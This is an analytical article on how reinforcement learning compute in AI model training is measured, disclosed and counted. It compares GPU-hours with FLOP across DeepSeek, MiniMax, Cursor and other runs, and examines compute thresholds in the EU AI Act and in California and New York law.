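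Models other than the one being trained can occupy many of the chips. *DeepTrans* (2025), which trains a translation model, used 8 of its 16 GPUs to run DeepSeek-V3 as the reward model. In *DoubleFree* (2026), which studies merging several expert models into one, the experts occupied 43% of the GPUs. A GPU-hour total may or may not include these chips, and it can't include scoring that a developer buys from another company. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains a research agent, lists $180 of purchased scoring in a budget of about $1,700.

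According to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), most task environments, such as the isolated computers on which a model tests its code, run on servers without GPUs. FLOP and GPU-hour figures exclude the computation on these servers, though the company pays for it.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the $294,000

DeepSeek published the cost of R1 in the supplement to the version of its paper that appeared in *Nature*.

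| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at an assumed $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero is an earlier model that DeepSeek trained from the V3 base model by reinforcement learning alone, on 512 chips for about 198 hours. DeepSeek filtered and rewrote its outputs and used them as some of the fine-tuning data for R1. It trained R1 on the same number of chips for about 80 hours, alternating fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The first line therefore covers reinforcement learning, while the third may also include some fine-tuning.

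The total excludes the base model, which cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It also excludes preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips.

The paper also gives enough detail to estimate R1-Zero's FLOP. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of 5.3 million rollouts. The paper doesn't give their average length. Epoch AI read about 4,000 tokens from a chart in the first version, but responses became much longer after step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. If rollouts averaged 4,000 to 10,000 tokens, at 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, the run took 0.6 to 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The chips could have done 3.6 × 10^23 in that time at their BF16 peak, so utilisation was only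 about 2 to 4%. Counting attention and the reference model would raise utilisation by half or more, still far below the 35% of pretraining.

This may be because the chips spent much of their time waiting for the longest rollouts to finish. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, or 16 per chip, and split them among 16 updates. There were 650 of these rounds, each lasting about 18 minutes. At 50 tokens a second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers, a rollout of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes and one of 65,536 takes 22.

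R1-Zero's reinforcement learning thus used 3.8% as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining but only 0.2 to 0.5% as many FLOP, and both figures are fair descriptions of the run.

They also show how an outside estimate can be roughly right by luck. In January 2025, before DeepSeek had published the number of rollouts per step, Epoch AI assumed 1,024 questions with 64 rollouts each, as in an earlier DeepSeek project. This was 128 times too many rollouts. Epoch AI estimated 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, some 40 to 100 times the range above, but its cost estimate of about $1 million was only five times DeepSeek's figure. The cost was closer because Epoch AI had also overestimated the chips' efficiency, assuming it was about the same as in pretraining, and this partly cancelled the first error. Epoch AI had named the number of rollouts as its largest uncertainty, but it had dismissed a utilisation of around 5%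 as unrealistic, and the real figure was probably even lower.

### MiniMax-M1: three weeks on 512 chips

*MiniMax-M1* reports that the full reinforcement learning run took three weeks on 512 H800s, at a rental cost of $534,700. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours at $2.07 each. Running at their BF16 peak for that long, the chips would have done 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is the upper limit for the run. If utilisation was between R1-Zero's 2% and the worked example's 14%, the run used 0.2 × 10^23 to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

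MiniMax describes several other stages separately from this run, including fine-tuning the model and building a reward model. The largest was a further 7.5 trillion tokens of pretraining on text chosen to prepare the model for reasoning. By the 6-FLOP rule, this took 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the upper limit for the reinforcement learning.

Choosing the tasks took compute too. MiniMax started with hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems and had a strong reasoning model attempt each one ten times. It then removed the problems that were too easy or that the model never solved, which left about 50,000. If it started with 200,000 problems, this filtering took 2 million attempts, more than all the rollouts in the worked example. Anyone repeating the project would need this compute, whether or not it counts toward a legal total.

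### Why steps, tasks and rollouts are poor substitutes

Companies sometimes give the number of training steps, tasks or rollouts instead of compute. None of these converts to FLOP without further information.

The number of rollouts per step can vary between training runs. *DEEPRUBRIC* reports 13.6 times fewer steps than a rival agent but only 6.8 times fewer rollouts, so it used twice as many rollouts per step. The training algorithm can also change how much a model improves per step. MiniMax found that its algorithm matched an established one in half the steps.

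The number of tasks is an even poorer guide to compute, because it leaves out both the attempts at each task and the work of selecting the tasks. Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one stage of training its Qwen3 models. But Patel and AJ argue that finding questions of the right difficulty must have taken extensive filtering and repeated runs of the model, and that a later stage used far more.

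Rollouts are the closest of the three to a measure of compute, but the chip time per rollout still varies severalfold. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a small project that trained a search agent, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model from the American company Reflection AI.

| Run | Active parameters | Rollouts | GPU-hours | GPU time per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 37 billion | 5.3 million | 101,000 | 1.1 minutes |
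| Glasseek | 9 billion | 12,800 | 1,536 | 7.2 minutes |
| Beam | 23.4 billion | over 100 million | about 7.1 million | up to 4.2 minutes |

Glasseek's model has a quarter of R1-Zero's active parameters, yet each of its rollouts took more than six times as much GPU time as R1-Zero's. Long waits for search results are one likely reason, and a small project also has less incentive to optimise its software.

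Beam is the largest of these runs by far. Reflection AI used 10,500 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips for four weeks, and the GPU-hours in the table assume that all of them ran throughout. Pretraining used 6,144 of the same chips for less than four weeks, or at most 4.1 million GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning therefore took at least 1.7 times as much chip time as pretraining, but it may well have used fewer FLOP. Pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6-FLOP rule. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, 100 million rollouts would need to average nearly 180,000 tokens to match that. If they averaged 50,000 tokens, reinforcement learning would have used 28% as many FLOP as pretraining. A company with such a run could truthfully say that reinforcement learning used more compute than pretraining or much less, depending on the unit.

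### What a company would have to state

*Glasseek* comes close to a disclosure that readers can check. It lists 100 steps, 16 tasks per step, 8 rollouts per task, 32 GPUs and about 48 hours, and the last two multiply to the 1,536 GPU-hours it reports. For a reader to check a figure in FLOP as well, a company would need to give:

- the active parameters of the model in training and of every reward, reference or judge model;
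- the number of rollouts generated, and how many of them the update used;
- the average tokens per rollout, including text that tools returned;
- how many updates used each rollout;
- the type of chip, the number format, and the GPU-hours for generation, scoring and updating separately;
- the definition behind any utilisation figure, including which chips and which operations it covers;
- whether the total includes failed runs, task selection, smaller experiments and the servers that ran the environments.

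A company that wants to keep its model's size secret could still publish the FLOP and GPU-hours for each job. Readers who also knew the chip type and number format could calculate each job's utilisation and check whether it was plausible. They could also compare the run with others in either FLOP or GPU-hours.

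## How fast has reinforcement learning compute grown?

Companies have reported reinforcement learning (RL) compute rising tenfold or twentyfold from one model to the next. The effect on total training compute depends on how much compute RL used before the increase, which is usually missing from headlines about these increases.

### Tenfold growth from a small base

Suppose RL takes r times as much compute as pretraining. If a company multiplies its RL compute by k and leaves pretraining unchanged, the formula for growth in total compute from the Grok 4 example simplifies to:

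(1 + kr) / (1 + r)

For a tenfold step, k is 10.

| RL before, relative to pretraining | RL after | Growth in total compute | RL's share of the new total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.01-fold | 1% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.09-fold | 9% |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8-fold | 50% |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5-fold | 91% |

The step in the top row takes extra compute equal to 0.9% of the pretraining run, which a company could free up by delaying a few experiments. The step in the bottom row takes as much extra compute as nine pretraining runs.

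RL compute that starts from a small base can't keep growing at its early rate for long. For example, RL might start at 1% of a company's total training compute. If RL then grows tenfold every four months while the total grows fourfold a year, RL will take up all of the company's training compute after ten months, leaving nothing for pretraining. From then on, RL can grow only as fast as the total does.

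### What Epoch AI knew in 2025

The fastest growth on record in 2025 was OpenAI's tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3. Epoch AI counted four months between the two releases, starting from the full version of o1, which works out to 1,000-fold a year. Counting from OpenAI's first announcement of o1, in September 2024, makes it seven months, or about 50-fold a year. Both rates come from a single pair of models, so neither is a trend.

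OpenAI gave no absolute amount for either model, so Epoch AI looked for clues in three models whose makers had published more:

- For DeepSeek-R1, it used its own earlier estimate that RL had taken about 20% as much compute as pretraining the base model. DeepSeek's later figures imply 0.2 to 0.5% for the main RL run, R1-Zero.
- NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra had an RL stage of 140,000 H100-hours. Epoch AI converted this to about 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B, from which NVIDIA had developed the model. The conversion assumed 30% utilisation. Epoch AI has since adopted 5 to 20% for RL, which would put the stage below 0.3%.
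- Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had only 90 RL steps, each with 64 problems and 8 rollouts per problem. Assuming 10,000 tokens per rollout, Epoch AI arrived at less than 10^20 FLOP, under 0.01% of pretraining.

With the correction for R1, RL used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining in all three cases. Epoch AI doubted that the NVIDIA and Microsoft models were a good guide to o1, because both had first been fine-tuned on reasoning generated by other models (R1 for NVIDIA's and o3-mini for Microsoft's). Such distillation can replace a lot of RL, but it requires a model that has already been trained to produce the examples.

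In a January 2025 essay, Dario Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, which fits these low figures. He said that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to raise spending to hundreds of millions and billions. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether the two small sums were estimates for real models or just examples. DeepSeek's later figure for R1, $294,000, is between those two sums. Going from $1 million to $1 billion takes three tenfold increases, or a year at the faster of the two rates above.

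### A forecast that depends on the starting point

From this evidence, Epoch AI forecast that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the total compute of the largest training runs "perhaps within a year". Its growth would then slow to the rate for training compute overall, which Epoch AI put at about fourfold a year. Epoch AI also said that growth might stall earlier if companies ran out of suitable problems, and that research costs could be much larger than the cost of the final run.

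When RL compute catches up with the largest training runs depends on how much of it o3 used. If o1 used as much as R1, o3 used ten times that. The table shows how long RL would then have taken to catch up, counting from o3's release in April 2025 and assuming that the largest runs used 10^26 FLOP at that time and grew fourfold a year.

| Assumed RL compute for o3 | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 7 months |
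|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^24 FLOP (Epoch AI's estimate for R1, times ten) | 6 months | 13 months |
| 10^23 FLOP (from DeepSeek's later figures, times ten) | 15 months | 32 months |

These cases range from October 2025 to December 2027. Epoch AI's "within a year" is near the early end, partly because its estimate for R1 was too high. The date could move earlier again for two reasons. Epoch AI thought o1 was probably a larger model than R1, since it cost much more to run, and a larger model uses more compute for the same number of rollouts. OpenAI may also have trained o1 for longer.

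### DeepSeek-V3.2: more than 10% of pretraining

The next useful figure came in December 2025, when *DeepSeek-V3.2* gave a post-training budget "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost". DeepSeek argued that open models had fallen behind closed ones partly because their developers spent too little on post-training, and presented this budget as a remedy.

The figure covers more than RL. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for six areas, including mathematics, programming and search, each with large-scale RL. The specialists were then used to generate training data for the final model, which was trained for thousands more RL steps. The paper doesn't break down the budget by stage, so RL alone could be below 10%.

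"Cost" suggests chip-hours or money. If DeepSeek meant a tenth of the 2.664 million GPU-hours it had used to pretrain V3, the budget was at least 266,000 hours. The growth this implies depends on which earlier model a reader compares it with:

- Against the 5,000 hours of post-training in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, it is at least 53-fold in a year.
- Against the 147,000 hours DeepSeek reported for R1, it is at least 1.8-fold.

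R1 is a fairer comparison for V3.2 than V3 is. V3 got its reasoning ability by distillation from the R1 series, but its 5,000 hours don't include training those R1 models. V3.2's budget probably does include training the specialist models that were distilled into the final one.

The share would be lower if measured in FLOP. V3's pretraining ran at 35% utilisation. If post-training ran at Epoch AI's figure of 5 to 20%, a tenth of the chip-hours would be 1.4 to 5.7% of the FLOP.

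### Composer: RL on top of a ready-made base

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported much higher shares on 9 February 2026. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) states that the company scaled RL "20x further on the same pretrained model" as Composer 1, released a few months earlier, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model did. The post gives no unit for either comparison.

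If all of the later model's post-training was RL and used only slightly more compute than pretraining, Composer 1's RL used about 5% as much compute as pretraining. In that case, the 20-fold increase in RL compute raised total training compute about 1.9-fold, from 1.05 to 2 times the pretraining compute.

The announcement doesn't name the base model, and a small model's pretraining compute is much easier to exceed with RL than a large model's. Matching the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V3, for example, takes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 0.5% of the 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP calculated earlier for GPT-6 Astra. A company can therefore use more compute for RL than for pretraining and still do far less RL than OpenAI or Google.

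Cursor built its next model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training. That training included further pretraining on code as well as RL, so the remaining three quarters isn't an RL share either.

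Reflection AI's Beam is better evidence because its developer reported RL separately. Its RL took at least 1.7 times as many chip-hours as pretraining, though it may have used far fewer FLOP than pretraining did.

### What the largest developers have disclosed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published RL's share of compute for any model released in 2026. The Grok 4 slide of July 2025, which has unlabelled bars, is still the closest any of them has come to disclosing it. Meta plotted Muse Spark's progress in RL steps, and Anthropic's best-known statement is still Amodei's essay.

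Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that Google's post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro probably used less than 5% as much compute as pretraining. They thought Google had increased post-training compute for Gemini 3 but was still using less than other leading companies. They put the figure for Alibaba's Qwen models at about 5%. These estimates cover all post-training, not only RL, and the analysis doesn't explain how they were made. They are still a useful contrast to Cursor's numbers because they suggest that some of the largest developers were using far less compute for RL than for pretraining at the start of 2026.

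RL's share of OpenAI's training compute probably rose in 2025, partly because pretraining did not grow. Kourabi and Patel report that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of progress therefore came from post-training. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. If pretraining compute halves, the ratio of RL to pretraining compute doubles even when RL compute stays the same.

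The trend since then is less clear. OpenAI published measurements of its base models in November 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets them as showing little change in pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, followed by steady improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI then pretrained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs. Its RL compute could have grown several-fold in 2026 while RL's share of total training compute fell.

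OpenAI's remarks about RL in 2026 don't establish how fast RL compute has grown. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI announced in August that it had paused RL for two weeks on models meant for release while it made its research systems more secure. The announcement doesn't give the size of the runs.

Microsoft has published enough to calculate the pretraining compute for MAI-Base-2, but not the RL compute. It pretrained the model on 16,000 GB200 chips for 38 days, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), which comes to 14.6 million GPU-hours. For RL on the same model, it uses software called Rocket, which can support runs of weeks or months on thousands of GPUs, according to Republic World's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI*. That description fits both three weeks on 2,000 GPUs, which would be 7% of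 the pretraining hours, and three months on 8,000, which would be 118%.

### Did growth slow down as forecast?

If RL compute was growing tenfold every four months, its growth must have slowed since. At that rate, it would have grown tenfold five times between April 2025 and December 2026, a 100,000-fold increase. Even from the lower starting point of 10^23 FLOP, OpenAI's latest model would have needed 10^28 FLOP of RL. At the 14% utilisation from the previous section's worked example, 100,000 of Astra's chips would take nine years to do that much.

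The seven-month rate is harder to rule out. From the same starting point, it implies about 7 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2026, roughly a tenth of the estimate for Astra's pretraining. OpenAI could easily have done that much RL, and if it did, the slowdown might not have begun.

So the disclosures support only part of Epoch AI's forecast. RL compute reached the scale of pretraining compute at some companies within about a year, clearly at Cursor and Reflection AI and perhaps at xAI. But the pretraining runs that Cursor and Reflection AI surpassed were fairly small, and the forecast was about the largest ones. It is unknown whether growth has since settled at fourfold a year, because no leading company has published RL compute for a series of models in the same unit.

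Better scores don't show how fast RL compute has grown. In a later article, Epoch AI judged that RL had probably become much more compute-efficient since o1 and o3, so a company could have improved its models a good deal without raising RL compute at the earlier pace.

### Three claims that get merged

Articles about the growth of RL often use evidence for one of the following claims to support another:

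- RL compute rose between two models from one company. OpenAI supports this for o1 and o3, and Cursor for Composer 1 and 1.5.
- RL's share of training rose. Composer 1.5 supports this as well, because its base model stayed the same. DeepSeek's figures suggest it for post-training, which went from 5.5% of V3's pretraining hours for R1 to more than 10% for V3.2.
- RL compute rose across the industry. This takes comparable figures from many companies, and the makers of the leading closed models don't publish them.

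Developers of open models do publish some. The table converts their chip-hours to H800-hours by peak BF16 speed.

| Model | Released | H800-hours or equivalent | What the hours cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 147,000 | All post-training |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | 258,000 | The RL run |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 266,000, if a tenth of V3's pretraining | All post-training |
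| Beam | 2026 | About 18 million | The RL run |

Reinforcement learning compute grew about 120-fold from R1 to Beam in less than two years, or at least twelvefold a year. This is well above fourfold, as expected from the arithmetic for developers who started from very little. But the comparison covers only four runs by three companies, and nearly all the growth comes from the last run, Beam. Without it, compute in the table less than doubles in 2025, though V3.2's figure is only a minimum.

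Some accounts generalise from one company. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, cites Composer 1.5 as evidence that post-training compute now exceeds pretraining compute "at frontier labs", although none of the leading companies had reported this.

Smaller changes of wording can also change the claim. Baseten, which sells computing services for AI models, calls DeepSeek's post-training budget an "RL budget". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Robinson attributed a quarter of Composer 2's pretraining to Kimi K2.5, while eWeek reports the figure as a quarter of all the model's compute. If The Decoder's version is right, Cursor would have done three times as much pretraining as Moonshot AI, in addition to its RL.

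In February 2026, a product head at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, said that more than half of its training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). This is a share of one contractor's projects, not the whole industry's, and a project to build a practice website for a model uses hardly any training compute. Kourabi and Patel also note that several AI companies mostly stopped hiring Scale AI after its deal with Meta, so the new mix of work may partly reflect which customers remained.

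### Companies choose which multiple to publish

A company that improves a model can usually choose which of several accurate growth figures to report, and it has good reason to choose a large one. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) reports 25 times as many synthetic training tasks as for Composer 2. It doesn't give the increase in compute, but other figures allow a rough estimate because both models started from the same version of Kimi K2.5.

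The newsletter handyai, in *Model Drop* (2026), puts Cursor's own training at 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute. Robinson's figure implies about 75% for Composer 2. If both are right, Cursor's own compute grew 1.9-fold, from 3 to 5.7 times the base model's compute, and total compute grew 1.7-fold. Composer 2.5 used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2.

For the model after that, Cursor switched to reporting total compute. It is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times more total compute. If half of that goes to pretraining and half to RL, RL compute will rise about sixfold from Composer 2.5, even if all of Cursor's earlier training was RL, but its share of total compute will fall from 85% to 50%.

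## What belongs in a model's compute total?

Lee Robinson of Cursor attributed about a quarter of Composer 2's compute to its base model, so his total included Moonshot AI's work on Kimi K2.5. That total measures all the compute that the model's abilities rest on. A developer can also honestly report only the compute it used itself, which for Cursor would leave out that quarter. Including the base model makes Composer 2's total only about a third larger, but it can make other models' totals ten times larger, so the choice can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold.

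### The disputed items

Several releases often share a base model, as o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series reportedly did. Each release needed all of the pretraining, so each total should arguably include all of it. But adding those totals together to estimate OpenAI's compute counts one pretraining run several times. Dividing the run equally among the releases fixes the sum, but then a model's total can change after the model is finished. A fourth release, for example, would cut each model's share of the pretraining from a third to a quarter. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) avoids the problem by counting training runs instead of products, so it counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model.

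Generating text for distillation takes a teacher model about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, which is usually little compared with the compute used to train the teacher. For example, Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude (recounted in Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). If the exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens and the teacher had 100 billion active parameters (both are guesses), generating them took 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, under 1% of the extra pretraining MiniMax gave its M1 model. MiniMax couldn't add Claude's training compute to its total because Anthropic doesn't publish the figure. The case for counting a teacher's training compute is strongest when the developer trained the teacher only for distillation, as DeepSeek did with the specialists it distilled into V4, because a teacher that the company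 also sells would exist anyway.

Synthetic data can come from a model no stronger than the one being trained. A developer may have a model rewrite web pages or invent practice problems, then discard most of the results. Anyone totaling the compute has to decide whether to include the compute used to generate the discarded text, and how to divide the compute for the dataset if the next three models also train on it.

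When a fault forces a team to restart a large run from an earlier saved version, a total calculated from GPU-hours includes the lost work, while the 6-FLOP rule normally leaves it out. It is harder to decide whether to count a run that the team abandons halfway. The released parameters contain nothing from that run, but the team may have needed it to find out which settings to avoid. The same is true of the many small experiments that come before a large run.

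### One model, six totals

Suppose a company releases a coding model called Heron, with the following history:

- The base model has 100 billion active parameters and trained on 50 trillion tokens, which took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Two other releases share it.
- Heron's own post-training took 1 × 10^25 FLOP.
- A teacher with 200 billion active parameters wrote 5 trillion tokens of the training text, for 2 × 10^24 FLOP.
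- The company had abandoned an earlier attempt at the base model after 20 trillion tokens, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.
- Training the teacher, which the company also sells, took 6 × 10^25 FLOP.
- Heron's share of the company's experiments was 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

| What the accountant counts | Heron's total |
|---|---|
| Post-training and a third of the base model | 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Post-training and the whole base model | 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
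| The above, plus writing the synthetic data | 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The above, plus the abandoned run | 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The above, plus training the teacher | 1.14 × 10^26 FLOP |
| The above, plus experiments | 1.94 × 10^26 FLOP |

The last total is nearly ten times the first, although every input is exact. Even without those two, the largest total is almost three times the smallest. Heron's total is above 10^25 FLOP in every row, but it passes 10^26 only if the count includes the teacher's training or the experiments.

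DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a real example. The 6-FLOP rule gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for its pretraining, so post-training has to add only a little over 3% to take the total past 10^25. Including the specialists would probably put the total above that threshold, but counting only the final model's own training might not.

### How much research compute goes into the final run?

Experiments are usually the largest item. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, compared three companies' total spending on research and development compute with their spending on the final runs of released models.

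| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Final runs' share of spending | Share of FLOP, if utilisation is 35% in final runs and 15% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 20% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 41% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 25% |

The two Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They didn't disclose what the final runs cost, so Denain and Wu estimated those costs from the FLOP of each released model. They assumed that pretraining ran at 15 to 35% utilisation and that a GPU-hour cost $1.50 to $3. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from around those ranges. Denain and Wu matched each period's spending to models released a quarter later, because companies pay for compute before a release.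 The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

MiniMax's share is the least certain because it depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but that is a lower bound because the calculation still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers services it bought but not hardware it owns, so its true share is probably below 12.3%.

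Denain and Wu warn that these are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Research wastes more chip time than a final run does, through failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs, so each dollar buys fewer operations. The last column of the table shows how much this could matter, using illustrative utilisation rates that are not Denain and Wu's. At those rates, the final runs' share roughly doubles but stays below half.

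A company that can learn from the leaders which ideas work should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this theory, but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu don't think three companies are enough to settle it. If the theory is right, a follower's total would look small even with all of its own experiments included, because other companies ran the experiments it learned from.

### The European Union's 10^25 presumption

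Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission's AI Office, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

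Under Recital 111 of the Act, "cumulative" compute includes compute for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. On that wording, Heron's total is at least 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek's specialists seem to belong in V4's total, since DeepSeek trained them to improve V4. Heron's teacher probably doesn't count towards Heron's total, because the company trained it as a product. The abandoned run could arguably count, since the team intended it to produce a better model.

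The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let developers estimate the total from the hardware or from the model's architecture, the two methods used in the DeepSeek-V3 example. Developers must record their method, and the estimate must be accurate to within 30%. A developer that logs its own chips' utilisation can achieve that accuracy, but an outsider usually can't. The 30% margin is small compared with the differences between the rows of Heron's table, so the total depends much more on what the developer counts than on the estimation method.

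The guidelines also set a lower compute threshold for what counts as a general-purpose model. The Commission's working paper suggested 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), but the final version uses 10^23.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, though Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes this as an indicative criterion, not a fixed rule. If the company can't know or estimate the original's training compute, the cutoff is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other, a third of the relevant threshold in each case, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A Commission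 spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that businesses making small changes should not carry the full burden.

According to Robinson, Cursor's training for Composer 2 took three times the compute of its base model, or nine times what the criterion requires. NVIDIA's reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1 405B took less than 1% of the original model's compute and would fall far short of the criterion. However, the criterion could miss a series of modifications. If three companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they receive, the total more than doubles, but none of them meets the criterion.

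### California and New York: 10^26

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the definition, which requires the total to include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A company that pretrains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold, even if it treats the two as separate projects. Integer operations count too, although the EU's wording doesn't mention them.

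Under this definition alone, anyone who briefly fine-tunes a very large open model could count as a frontier developer. A second definition prevents that by requiring that a "frontier developer" itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. For Composer 2, Moonshot AI's pretraining would count towards the model's compute total but not towards Cursor's status as a frontier developer.

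| Item | EU AI Act, recital 111 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the base model | Named | Named, as the original training run |
| Fine-tuning | Named | Named |
| Reinforcement learning | Covered by the general wording | Named |
| Writing synthetic data | Named | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Abandoned runs and experiments | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

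An earlier California bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, instead set a separate threshold for models made by fine-tuning a covered model, at 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of over $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10^26. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* gives its effective date as January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 had two tests that California's law lacks. Training had to cost over $100 million, and a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as one if its own compute cost over $5 million. Because the student inherited the teacher's status, the distillation test would have covered it without adding the teacher's compute to its total. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought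 it much closer to California's law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the two laws with a similar one in Illinois, all three built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Who gets to see the number?

In the EU, regulators can get a model's compute total, which generally isn't public. Annex XI of the AI Act includes training compute in the technical documentation that a developer must give the AI Office on request. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, but being listed doesn't reveal how far a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, or whether the Commission designated the model for another reason.

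Whether California's SB-53 applies to a model depends on a compute figure that the law doesn't require companies to publish. Developers must post a transparency report before releasing a frontier model. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* lists the report's contents, which include the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, but not training compute. Large developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue, must also include the results of their risk assessments. Incident reports and assessments of risk from internal use go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests, according to the California Legislature's *Cal SB53 artificial intelligence models large developers*.

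A transparency report doesn't prove that a model passed 10^26, because companies also publish similar documents for smaller models. These reports don't have to disclose as much about compute as Anthropic did when it said that one model was under 10^26.

### California's review of the line

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026. As of August, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no filed report. The department can only advise, and changing the threshold takes a new law, whereas the European Commission can amend its threshold itself.

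One option is to lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, the European figure. That would cover models trained with about as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP), and it would cover Heron whichever of its six totals is used. It would still exclude DeepSeek-V3 and R1, at a little over 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Whether it covered DeepSeek-V4-Pro would depend on how that model's compute is counted.

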